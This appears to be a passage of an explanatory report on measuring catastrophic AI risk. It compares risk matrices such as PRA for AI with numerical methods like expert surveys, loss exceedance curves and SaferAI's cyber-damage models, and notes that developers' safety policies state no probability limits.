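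The depth of an assessment also affects the result. PRA for AI's simpler protocols have assessors work through broad groups of system characteristics, while the most detailed ones cover the characteristics one by one. A detailed assessment may raise the level by uncovering a danger that the simpler one missed, or lower it by dividing a known danger into narrower scenarios. A company's rating could therefore fall from 8 to 6 after it switches to a more detailed protocol, even if its system is no safer. Readers can at least see the switch from the card's code for the type of assessment.

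Risks can also add up across companies. Suppose ten companies each have a system with a 0.9% chance of causing an HSL-6 catastrophe. Each system scores 8. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes such a catastrophe is 8.6%. That combined risk would score 9, but no company's report card shows it. A regulator would need to calculate it, since no single company has the necessary information. Wisakanto and colleagues list correlated failures across several AI systems as a subject for future research.

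### One cell for many outcomes

Even a single, well-defined danger usually has many possible outcomes. Wars and epidemics have heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large outcomes are rare but account for much of the total harm. The table below shows four mutually exclusive outcomes for an invented example of an attack that uses an AI system.

| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths | Levels | Risk level |
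|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 20% | 20 | HSL-2, LL-8 | 5 |
| **10,000** | 2% | 200 | HSL-3, LL-7 | 6 |
| **1 million** | 0.2% | 2,000 | HSL-4, LL-6 | 6 |
| **100 million** | 0.02% | 20,000 | HSL-5, LL-5 | 6 |

Three assessors can agree about every outcome and its probability, calculate correctly, and still get different risk levels. One who records only the most likely harmful outcome gets a 5, and one who records only the worst gets a 6. A third might record the probability of any harm, about 22%, and the average death toll if harm occurs, 100,000. That combination is HSL-4 and LL-8, which gives a risk level of 8.

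PRA for AI lets assessors record all four rows, which is the best option. But the last three rows get the same risk level, even though expected deaths rise tenfold from each row to the next. Readers therefore can't tell from the levels that the least likely outcome accounts for 90% of the expected deaths.

The UK's National Risk Register avoids giving one risk several ratings by assessing only the reasonable worst-case scenario, so the rating depends on which extremes officials exclude as highly unlikely. If officials excluded outcomes with a probability below 1% in this example, they would plan for 10,000 deaths and leave out 99% of the expected deaths. If they excluded only outcomes below 0.1%, they would plan for 1 million deaths and still leave out 90%.

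Leaving out the most extreme outcomes is sensible when deciding how many hospital beds or emergency generators a country should have, because nobody can prepare fully for every extreme. It is less suitable for deciding whether a company should release an AI system. That decision can cause or prevent the extreme outcome, so an assessment that leaves out that outcome omits most of what is at stake.

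### Spreading 100 points over five levels

In MIT FutureTech's 2026 Delphi survey, experts divided 100 points among severity levels for harm between 2025 and 2030. An expert could give 40 points to "substantial" harm and 15 to "catastrophic" harm instead of choosing a single level to describe the risk.

Saeri and colleagues recruited the 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

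The experts considered a "business as usual" future, in which organisations and governments continued their existing practices without new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" future, in which they made cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm on this scale could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

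| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyber attacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| **Concentration of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
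| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The average severities are almost identical, but the chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. An average hides this difference because very different spreads of points can produce the same number. If an expert put all 100 points on level 3, the average would be 3, the same as if they put 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic", although the second answer means an even chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* reduces each risk to a single dot, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. The plot is easy to read, but it again hides how the experts spread their 100 points.

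PRA for AI's bands would hide some of the differences too. All five business-as-usual probabilities are in LL-8. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyber attacks falls by 9 percentage points but stays in LL-8, while the chance from competition falls by only slightly more, about 10 points, and moves to LL-7.

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues caution that the largest reductions don't necessarily show where action would be most effective, because the risks that started highest had the most room to fall. They described the mitigations briefly to avoid anchoring the experts on a figure such as a share of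 GDP, so the experts probably had different policies in mind.

The 95% intervals around the percentages show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't measure whether such experts are right. The panel specialised in AI risks and had no record of accurate forecasting. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and may worry most about their own speciality. When the whole panel chose three main concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyber attacks, more than chose any other risk, so that result doesn't come only from specialists. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity.

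Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for disasters that kill hundreds of times as many people. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is weak confirmation, since a factor of ten could turn 15% into 1.5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends rough estimates like these on more practical grounds. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers can't wait for better numbers if doing nothing is one of the options.

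The survey also shows why pooling risks matters. Taken at face value, the panel's averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the highest figure for a single risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyber attacks".

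### When the reasoning behind a small number is wrong

The formula from Ord and colleagues, which earlier cast doubt on very low estimates of extinction risk, also applies to safety arguments for a single AI system. Suppose a developer argues that its model has only a 1 in a billion chance of causing a global pandemic, because the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The argument looks sound, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the probability of a pandemic is 1 in 2,000. The formula then gives:

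P(pandemic) = (0.99 × 1 in a billion) + (0.01 × 1 in 2,000) ≈ 5 in a million

The result is 5,000 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the pandemic is rated HSL-6, the developer's estimate falls in the table's gap and has no risk level, while the corrected estimate is LL-3 and scores 7. Better calculations within the same argument would hardly help, because lowering the developer's estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would reduce the total by only 0.02%.

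A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious errors is probably higher. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, and audits found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use. The missing zero and misplaced poker hands in PRA for AI's tables show that careful people make such mistakes too. But most errors don't overturn a conclusion, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often a safety argument fails.

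To find where an argument might fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a calculation:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

For the pandemic, the theory might be a general view of what AI systems can learn from text. The model would be the list of steps an attacker has to complete, and the calculation would multiply their probabilities. If the theory and the calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being right and the model has a 99% chance, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance of being right, which leaves a 1.2% chance of error.

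A flaw in a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the estimate is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be far higher. Correcting for possible flaws also matters much less for common harms. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the correction might raise a 10% risk to only 10.001%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody can measure it and the answer depends heavily on it. If that probability were 1 in 2 billion in the example instead of 1 in 2,000, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing to the overall risk. The formula can therefore show that a tiny estimate needs more support, but it can't provide a reliable replacement.

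*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists have published no probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of a chance below 10^−40. That figure assumes that the physics behind it is right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physics is wrong, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it is. The total is then 1 in a billion, which is 10^31 times as high as 10^−40. Both of those inputs are guesses, so the result doesn't show that the collider is dangerous. But someone deciding whether to switch it on has to consider how much confidence the theory deserves, as well as what it predicts.

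AI developers have a harder task than the physicists because they have no theory of what their systems can do that is as well tested. Wisakanto and colleagues accept arguments that a system is unable to cause a harm, but point out that failing to find an ability doesn't prove it is absent. They expect that, more often than not, tests will miss some of what a system can do. If the chance of a flaw in the developer's argument were 10% instead of 1%, the probability of a pandemic would be 1 in 20,000, or LL-4.

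A second, independent argument would help much more than a more precise version of the first. Suppose the developer can also show that companies selling synthetic DNA would refuse the attacker's orders, and this argument also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Assuming the chance of a pandemic is still 1 in 2,000 when both are flawed, the total chance of a pandemic falls to about 1 in 20 million, or LL-1. But if the second argument is flawed in half of the cases where the first is, the total is about 1 in 400,000 and the scenario stays in LL-3. This could happen if both arguments rely on the same expert's view of what an attacker would need.

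## Redesigned matrices and numerical alternatives

A developer's estimate can be misunderstood even when two independent arguments support it, because the people who decide whether to release a system often see only the finished matrix. Sutherland and colleagues tested how well the British public reads risk matrices in two randomised online experiments, and found that relabelling the axes helped readers much more than redrawing the table.

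### How people read a matrix

In the first experiment, 1,426 people answered questions about two imaginary flood risks. Each person saw the risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grow towards the top right, or a short paragraph. The matrices used the likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register. For eight easy questions, people read off a value or said which risk was more likely. Another 18 questions required comparisons, such as which of two risks had dropped more in likelihood. These are harder because moving down one level reduces probability far more at the top of the scale than near the bottom.

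People got most of the easy questions right but averaged only 7 to 8 out of 18 on the comparisons. Scores were about half a question higher with the matrix with growing cells than with the text, but the other two matrices did not improve scores significantly over the text.

The second experiment had 1,273 new participants. The researchers told all of them that each level was five times the one below. Some then saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw them numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied the format and whether the explanation of each level was on the axes or in a separate key. The table shows the average score out of 18 on the comparisons.

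| Labels and explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 5, separate key** | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| **1 to 5, on the axes or in the text** | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| **1 to 625, separate key** | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| **1 to 625, on the axes or in the text** | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

Overall, the 1-to-625 labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times as likely one risk was as another, which people could almost answer by reading the new labels. Evidently, telling people once that a scale is multiplicative is not enough if its labels look evenly spaced.

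The grid itself seems to matter less, since plain text with the better labels and a separate key did about as well as the matrices. But each matrix showed only one or two risks, and a grid might be more useful with twenty.

Even with the better labels, people got about four in ten comparisons wrong. Most had no experience with matrices, and experienced users may respond differently, since they did comparatively well with the standard format. The experiments also measured understanding, and better understanding may not lead to better decisions. With every format, people had the same slight preference for reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood.

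### Logarithmic axes and ratings of evidence

PRA for AI could make the same fix by labeling its columns "700 deaths" or "3.5 million deaths" instead of HSL-3 or HSL-5, and its rows "1 in 10" or "1 in 10,000" instead of LL-8 or LL-5. Readers could then see from these numbers that the industrial accident and the pandemic described earlier are in the wrong order.

A designer can go further and remove the cells. On logarithmic axes, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 deaths is as long as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. All risks with the same expected harm then lie on a straight diagonal line, because

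log(probability) + log(severity) = log(expected harm)

On logarithmic axes, the curves of equal risk that cut through Cox's cells become straight lines, and the designer can place the boundaries between risk levels along them. Assessors can draw an uncertain estimate as a box. If an assessor expects 1,000 to 100,000 deaths with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the box shows the whole range, whereas in PRA for AI's workbook the assessor can enter only one cell.

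Logarithmic graphs are harder to read than ordinary ones. In a survey of professional ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes. Labels in ordinary numbers, such as "1,000 deaths" instead of 10^3, should help. A common denominator might also help, because more people misjudge which of two risks is larger when one is "1 in 500" and the other "1 in 100" than when both are out of 500. The researchers switched to a fixed denominator for their second experiment for this reason. But PRA for AI's bands would need a denominator of 100 million, which few people could use comfortably.

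Multiplicative labels are also accurate only if each level is the same multiple of the one below it. That is roughly true of the Register's likelihood scale, but its impact scale is ordinal, so labelling the top impact level "625" would imply a measurement that nobody has made.

Neither repair shows how good the evidence is. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven recommends rating it separately. Under a scheme by Flage and Aven (2009), the evidence is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and people understand the processes involved. It is weak if at least one of these is true: the assumptions are crude, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or the processes are poorly understood. Everything else is in between. Aven (2017) applies such ratings to risk matrices, so two risks in the same cell can have different ratings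 for evidence.

If each level has an evidence rating beside it, a manager can see whether the level is based on test runs or a hunch, and can ask for more investigation or a wider safety margin when it is a hunch. Assessors using PRA for AI already record the quality of their evidence, so adding a one-word rating to each level would take little work.

But the manager can't tell from a rating of "weak" whether the estimate could be off by a factor of three or three thousand, or in which direction. Nearly every AI catastrophe scenario would also be rated weak, so the rating would barely distinguish the worst risks from one another. A numerical range is more informative, if the assessor can give one.

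### What a loss exceedance curve keeps

A loss exceedance curve shows the probability of losing at least each amount. Insurers have long used these curves for storms and earthquakes. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies and expects one of five results in a year: no loss, or a total loss of one of the four amounts below. (The figures are invented.)

| Loss in a year | Probability of exactly this loss | Probability of at least this loss | The same, if staff must approve large orders |
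|---|---|---|---|
| **€100,000** | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| **€1 million** | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| **€10 million** | 2.5% | 3% | 0% |
| **€100 million** | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

To build the curve, the analyst adds up the second column from the bottom. The chance of losing at least €10 million is 0.5% + 2.5%, or 3%, and adding another 7% gives the 10% chance of losing at least €1 million. The analyst then plots the third column against the first.

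The area under the curve is the expected loss. Here the curve is a staircase, so the area is the width of each step multiplied by its height:

(€100,000 × 30%) + (€900,000 × 10%) + (€9 million × 3%) + (€90 million × 0.5%) = €840,000

Suppose the company requires staff to approve any large order, which limits the worst losses to €1 million. The expected loss falls by 86%, to €120,000. A matrix with a top severity band of "€1 million or more" and a likelihood band of "5% to 50%" would show no change, because the chance of losing at least €1 million is still 10%. The curve shows both the improvement and the remaining risk.

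A company can also use a curve to set different limits for losses of different sizes. If the board accepts at most a 5% chance of losing €1 million or more and a 1% chance of losing €10 million or more, the agent exceeds both limits without the approval rule and only the first with it. The board can then decide whether to pay for another safeguard against medium-sized losses or revise the first limit.

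Real losses can take any value, so analysts usually simulate them. They might simulate 10,000 possible years and sort the yearly totals by size. The company then has a 1% chance of losing at least as much in a year as the 100th largest total. Dividing one scenario into 25 narrower ones lowers the result in PRA for AI, but not in this simulation, because it adds up all the losses in each year.

The analyst still has to decide how the losses are related. If the company buys a second agent with the same curve and the two fail independently, the chance that both lose €100 million in the same year is 0.0025%. If a shared flaw always makes them fail together, the chance is 0.5%, which is 200 times as high.

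Each curve also needs a single unit. A company can draw one curve for money and another for deaths, but a curve for lost trust or violated rights needs a measure that people accept. A single smooth curve can look as certain as a grade in a cell, so when experts disagree, drawing one curve for each expert is more honest.

### A numerical model of AI-assisted cyber attacks

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has worked out how to apply such methods to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to produce statements such as "an X% chance of more than $Y in annual cyber damage". Each such statement gives one point on an exceedance curve.

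The most detailed application comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, they multiply four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each factor by half, the damage rises to about $250 million, because 1.5 multiplied by itself four times is about 5. (These inputs are invented, but they show how four modest changes can add up to a large one.)

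The researchers derived the probability of success from a chain of steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded.

They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, using police and government figures, security companies' reports and past cases, and had a specialist review each model. They then linked each factor to one of two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts judged how much a factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task.

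This step depends on judgement more than any other. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After a discussion led by superforecasters, they answered again. The process takes weeks or months, and one attack model, for ransomware against small businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only that one. For the other eight attack models, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave estimates as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values.

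A simulation then combines the estimates. Each run takes all the factors from the same expert, so an expert's general pessimism carries through the whole run. The simulation uses the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. For example, an expert might think AI will most likely double the number of attackers but could leave it unchanged or multiply it by 15. The simulation's formula for quantities gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme, so the average multiplier is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15) ÷ 6 = 4, twice what an assessor would report from the best guess alone.

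In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Results from the ransomware model, the only model with estimates from both human experts and the language model, support this advice. The two sets of probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons of the total increase in risk, the human figure was more than ten times as high. The eight models without human estimates may therefore understate the danger.

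The human results were also so skewed that the average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Someone who reported a typical outcome and someone who reported the average would describe very different risks from the same simulation, and a band cannot show this.

The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The researchers measured how closely the experts followed this pattern, with 1 as a perfect match, and scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert estimated that a factor would be only a third of its baseline value once attackers had AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

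### Whether numbers improve on bands

Krisper and Thomas et al. would replace matrices with numerical methods. But an expert doesn't know any more by writing "0.3%" instead of choosing the band LL-6, and a simulation can't correct a bad guess about how attackers behave.

Using numbers prevents new errors after the experts have made their guesses. It avoids rounding at every step, preserves the difference between a 12% risk and a 90% risk, and rules out ranking two cells in the wrong order. As with the written multipliers for the payroll attack, readers can also see exactly where the experts disagree.

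Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals hardly change, someone can go back and find the error, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. This works only if the totals are reliable, but early and later counts of the damage from NotPetya differed by a factor of about eight.

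Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford favoured a compromise. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, and carefully chosen scenarios where the error bars would be "unacceptably large". They think cyber attacks are well suited to numerical estimates because existing records provide a baseline and because AI will probably cause minor attacks, which analysts can learn from, before major ones. They consider harm to fundamental rights or to public information inherently qualitative.

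Their proposal keeps the matrix as a way to display estimates and to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, provided each category corresponds to a numerical range. Wisakanto, who led the work on PRA for AI, and Murray, who led SaferAI's work, both co-wrote the memo, so the two camps may be closer than the debate over matrices suggests.

Caputo and colleagues leave open how to decide when error bars are too large. An assessor could first check whether the range crosses the risk limit, and look for better evidence only if it does. The width of the range is probably the wrong test, because a wide range can still settle a decision. If an estimate runs from 0.1% to 10% a year and the limit is 0.01%, the system fails at every point in the range. If the limit is 1%, the same estimate doesn't settle the decision, but a scenario described in words wouldn't either.

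In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) set out the remaining problems, which a workshop of 22 experts examined. The most technical is how the inputs depend on each other. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be related, and ten inputs have 45. Most models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Errors in the same direction compound instead of partly cancelling out, as with the payroll attack's multipliers. SaferAI's models allow for some dependence by linking the factors to the same tests and taking all the estimates in a run from one expert.

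Any list of scenarios is incomplete. A model of nine attacks leaves out every other attack, so its total is closer to a lower limit on the risk. That is enough to compare two safeguards, but a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe needs an upper limit. The models also describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

There is no record of AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers an AI system, measure how much it helps them with one step of an attack, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Even if the models disagree about the total damage, they might agree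 on which safeguard prevents the most, and that may be all a decision-maker needs to know.

More detail doesn't necessarily make a model better. Some workshop participants thought that current data were too poor to justify complicated models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. Replacing human experts with language models would make detailed models cheaper, but AI systems would then be helping to estimate the danger from AI systems. Poor data are a good reason to keep a model simple and publish its ranges, but a much weaker reason to prefer bands, since someone who chooses a band for each step relies on the same data and then discards some of the detail.

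### Risk limits without probabilities

An exceedance curve is most useful when a company has stated how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such statements in the safety policies of 12 AI developers. No developer stated its limit as a severity combined with a probability.

Some AI developers give numbers for severity. xAI's limit for misuse refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures specify a severity, which is the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve, but not the acceptable probability of exceeding it, which is the vertical axis. Since no one can reduce the probability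 of 100 deaths to zero, a reader can't tell whether xAI would accept a 1 in 100 chance or only a 1 in a million chance.

Other numbers in the policies describe what a model can do. A system reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it achieves a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that progress took in 2024. Outsiders could in principle check this, but it measures a source of danger rather than the probability of harm, which also depends on who uses the system and what safeguards are in place.

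The evaluators have a stake in the question. They did the work at SaferAI, which promotes numerical models, and they scored the policies against a framework that several of them helped to write. They also judged only the policies, so a company with undisclosed internal limits would get no credit. But the finding about probabilities doesn't depend on the scores, and readers can check it against the policies.

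Later changes have not clearly closed the gap. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the evaluation, but its system cards from July and September, quoted earlier, used the words "very low" and "low" to rate the risk. Legislators have also been more specific about severity than about probability. Jackson and colleagues summarise California's SB 53 as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and "plausibly" could mean almost any probability. According to Stelling and colleagues, the same law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. The fines could make companies take their policies more seriously, but they also give companies a reason not to publish a number that someone could later prove they had exceeded.
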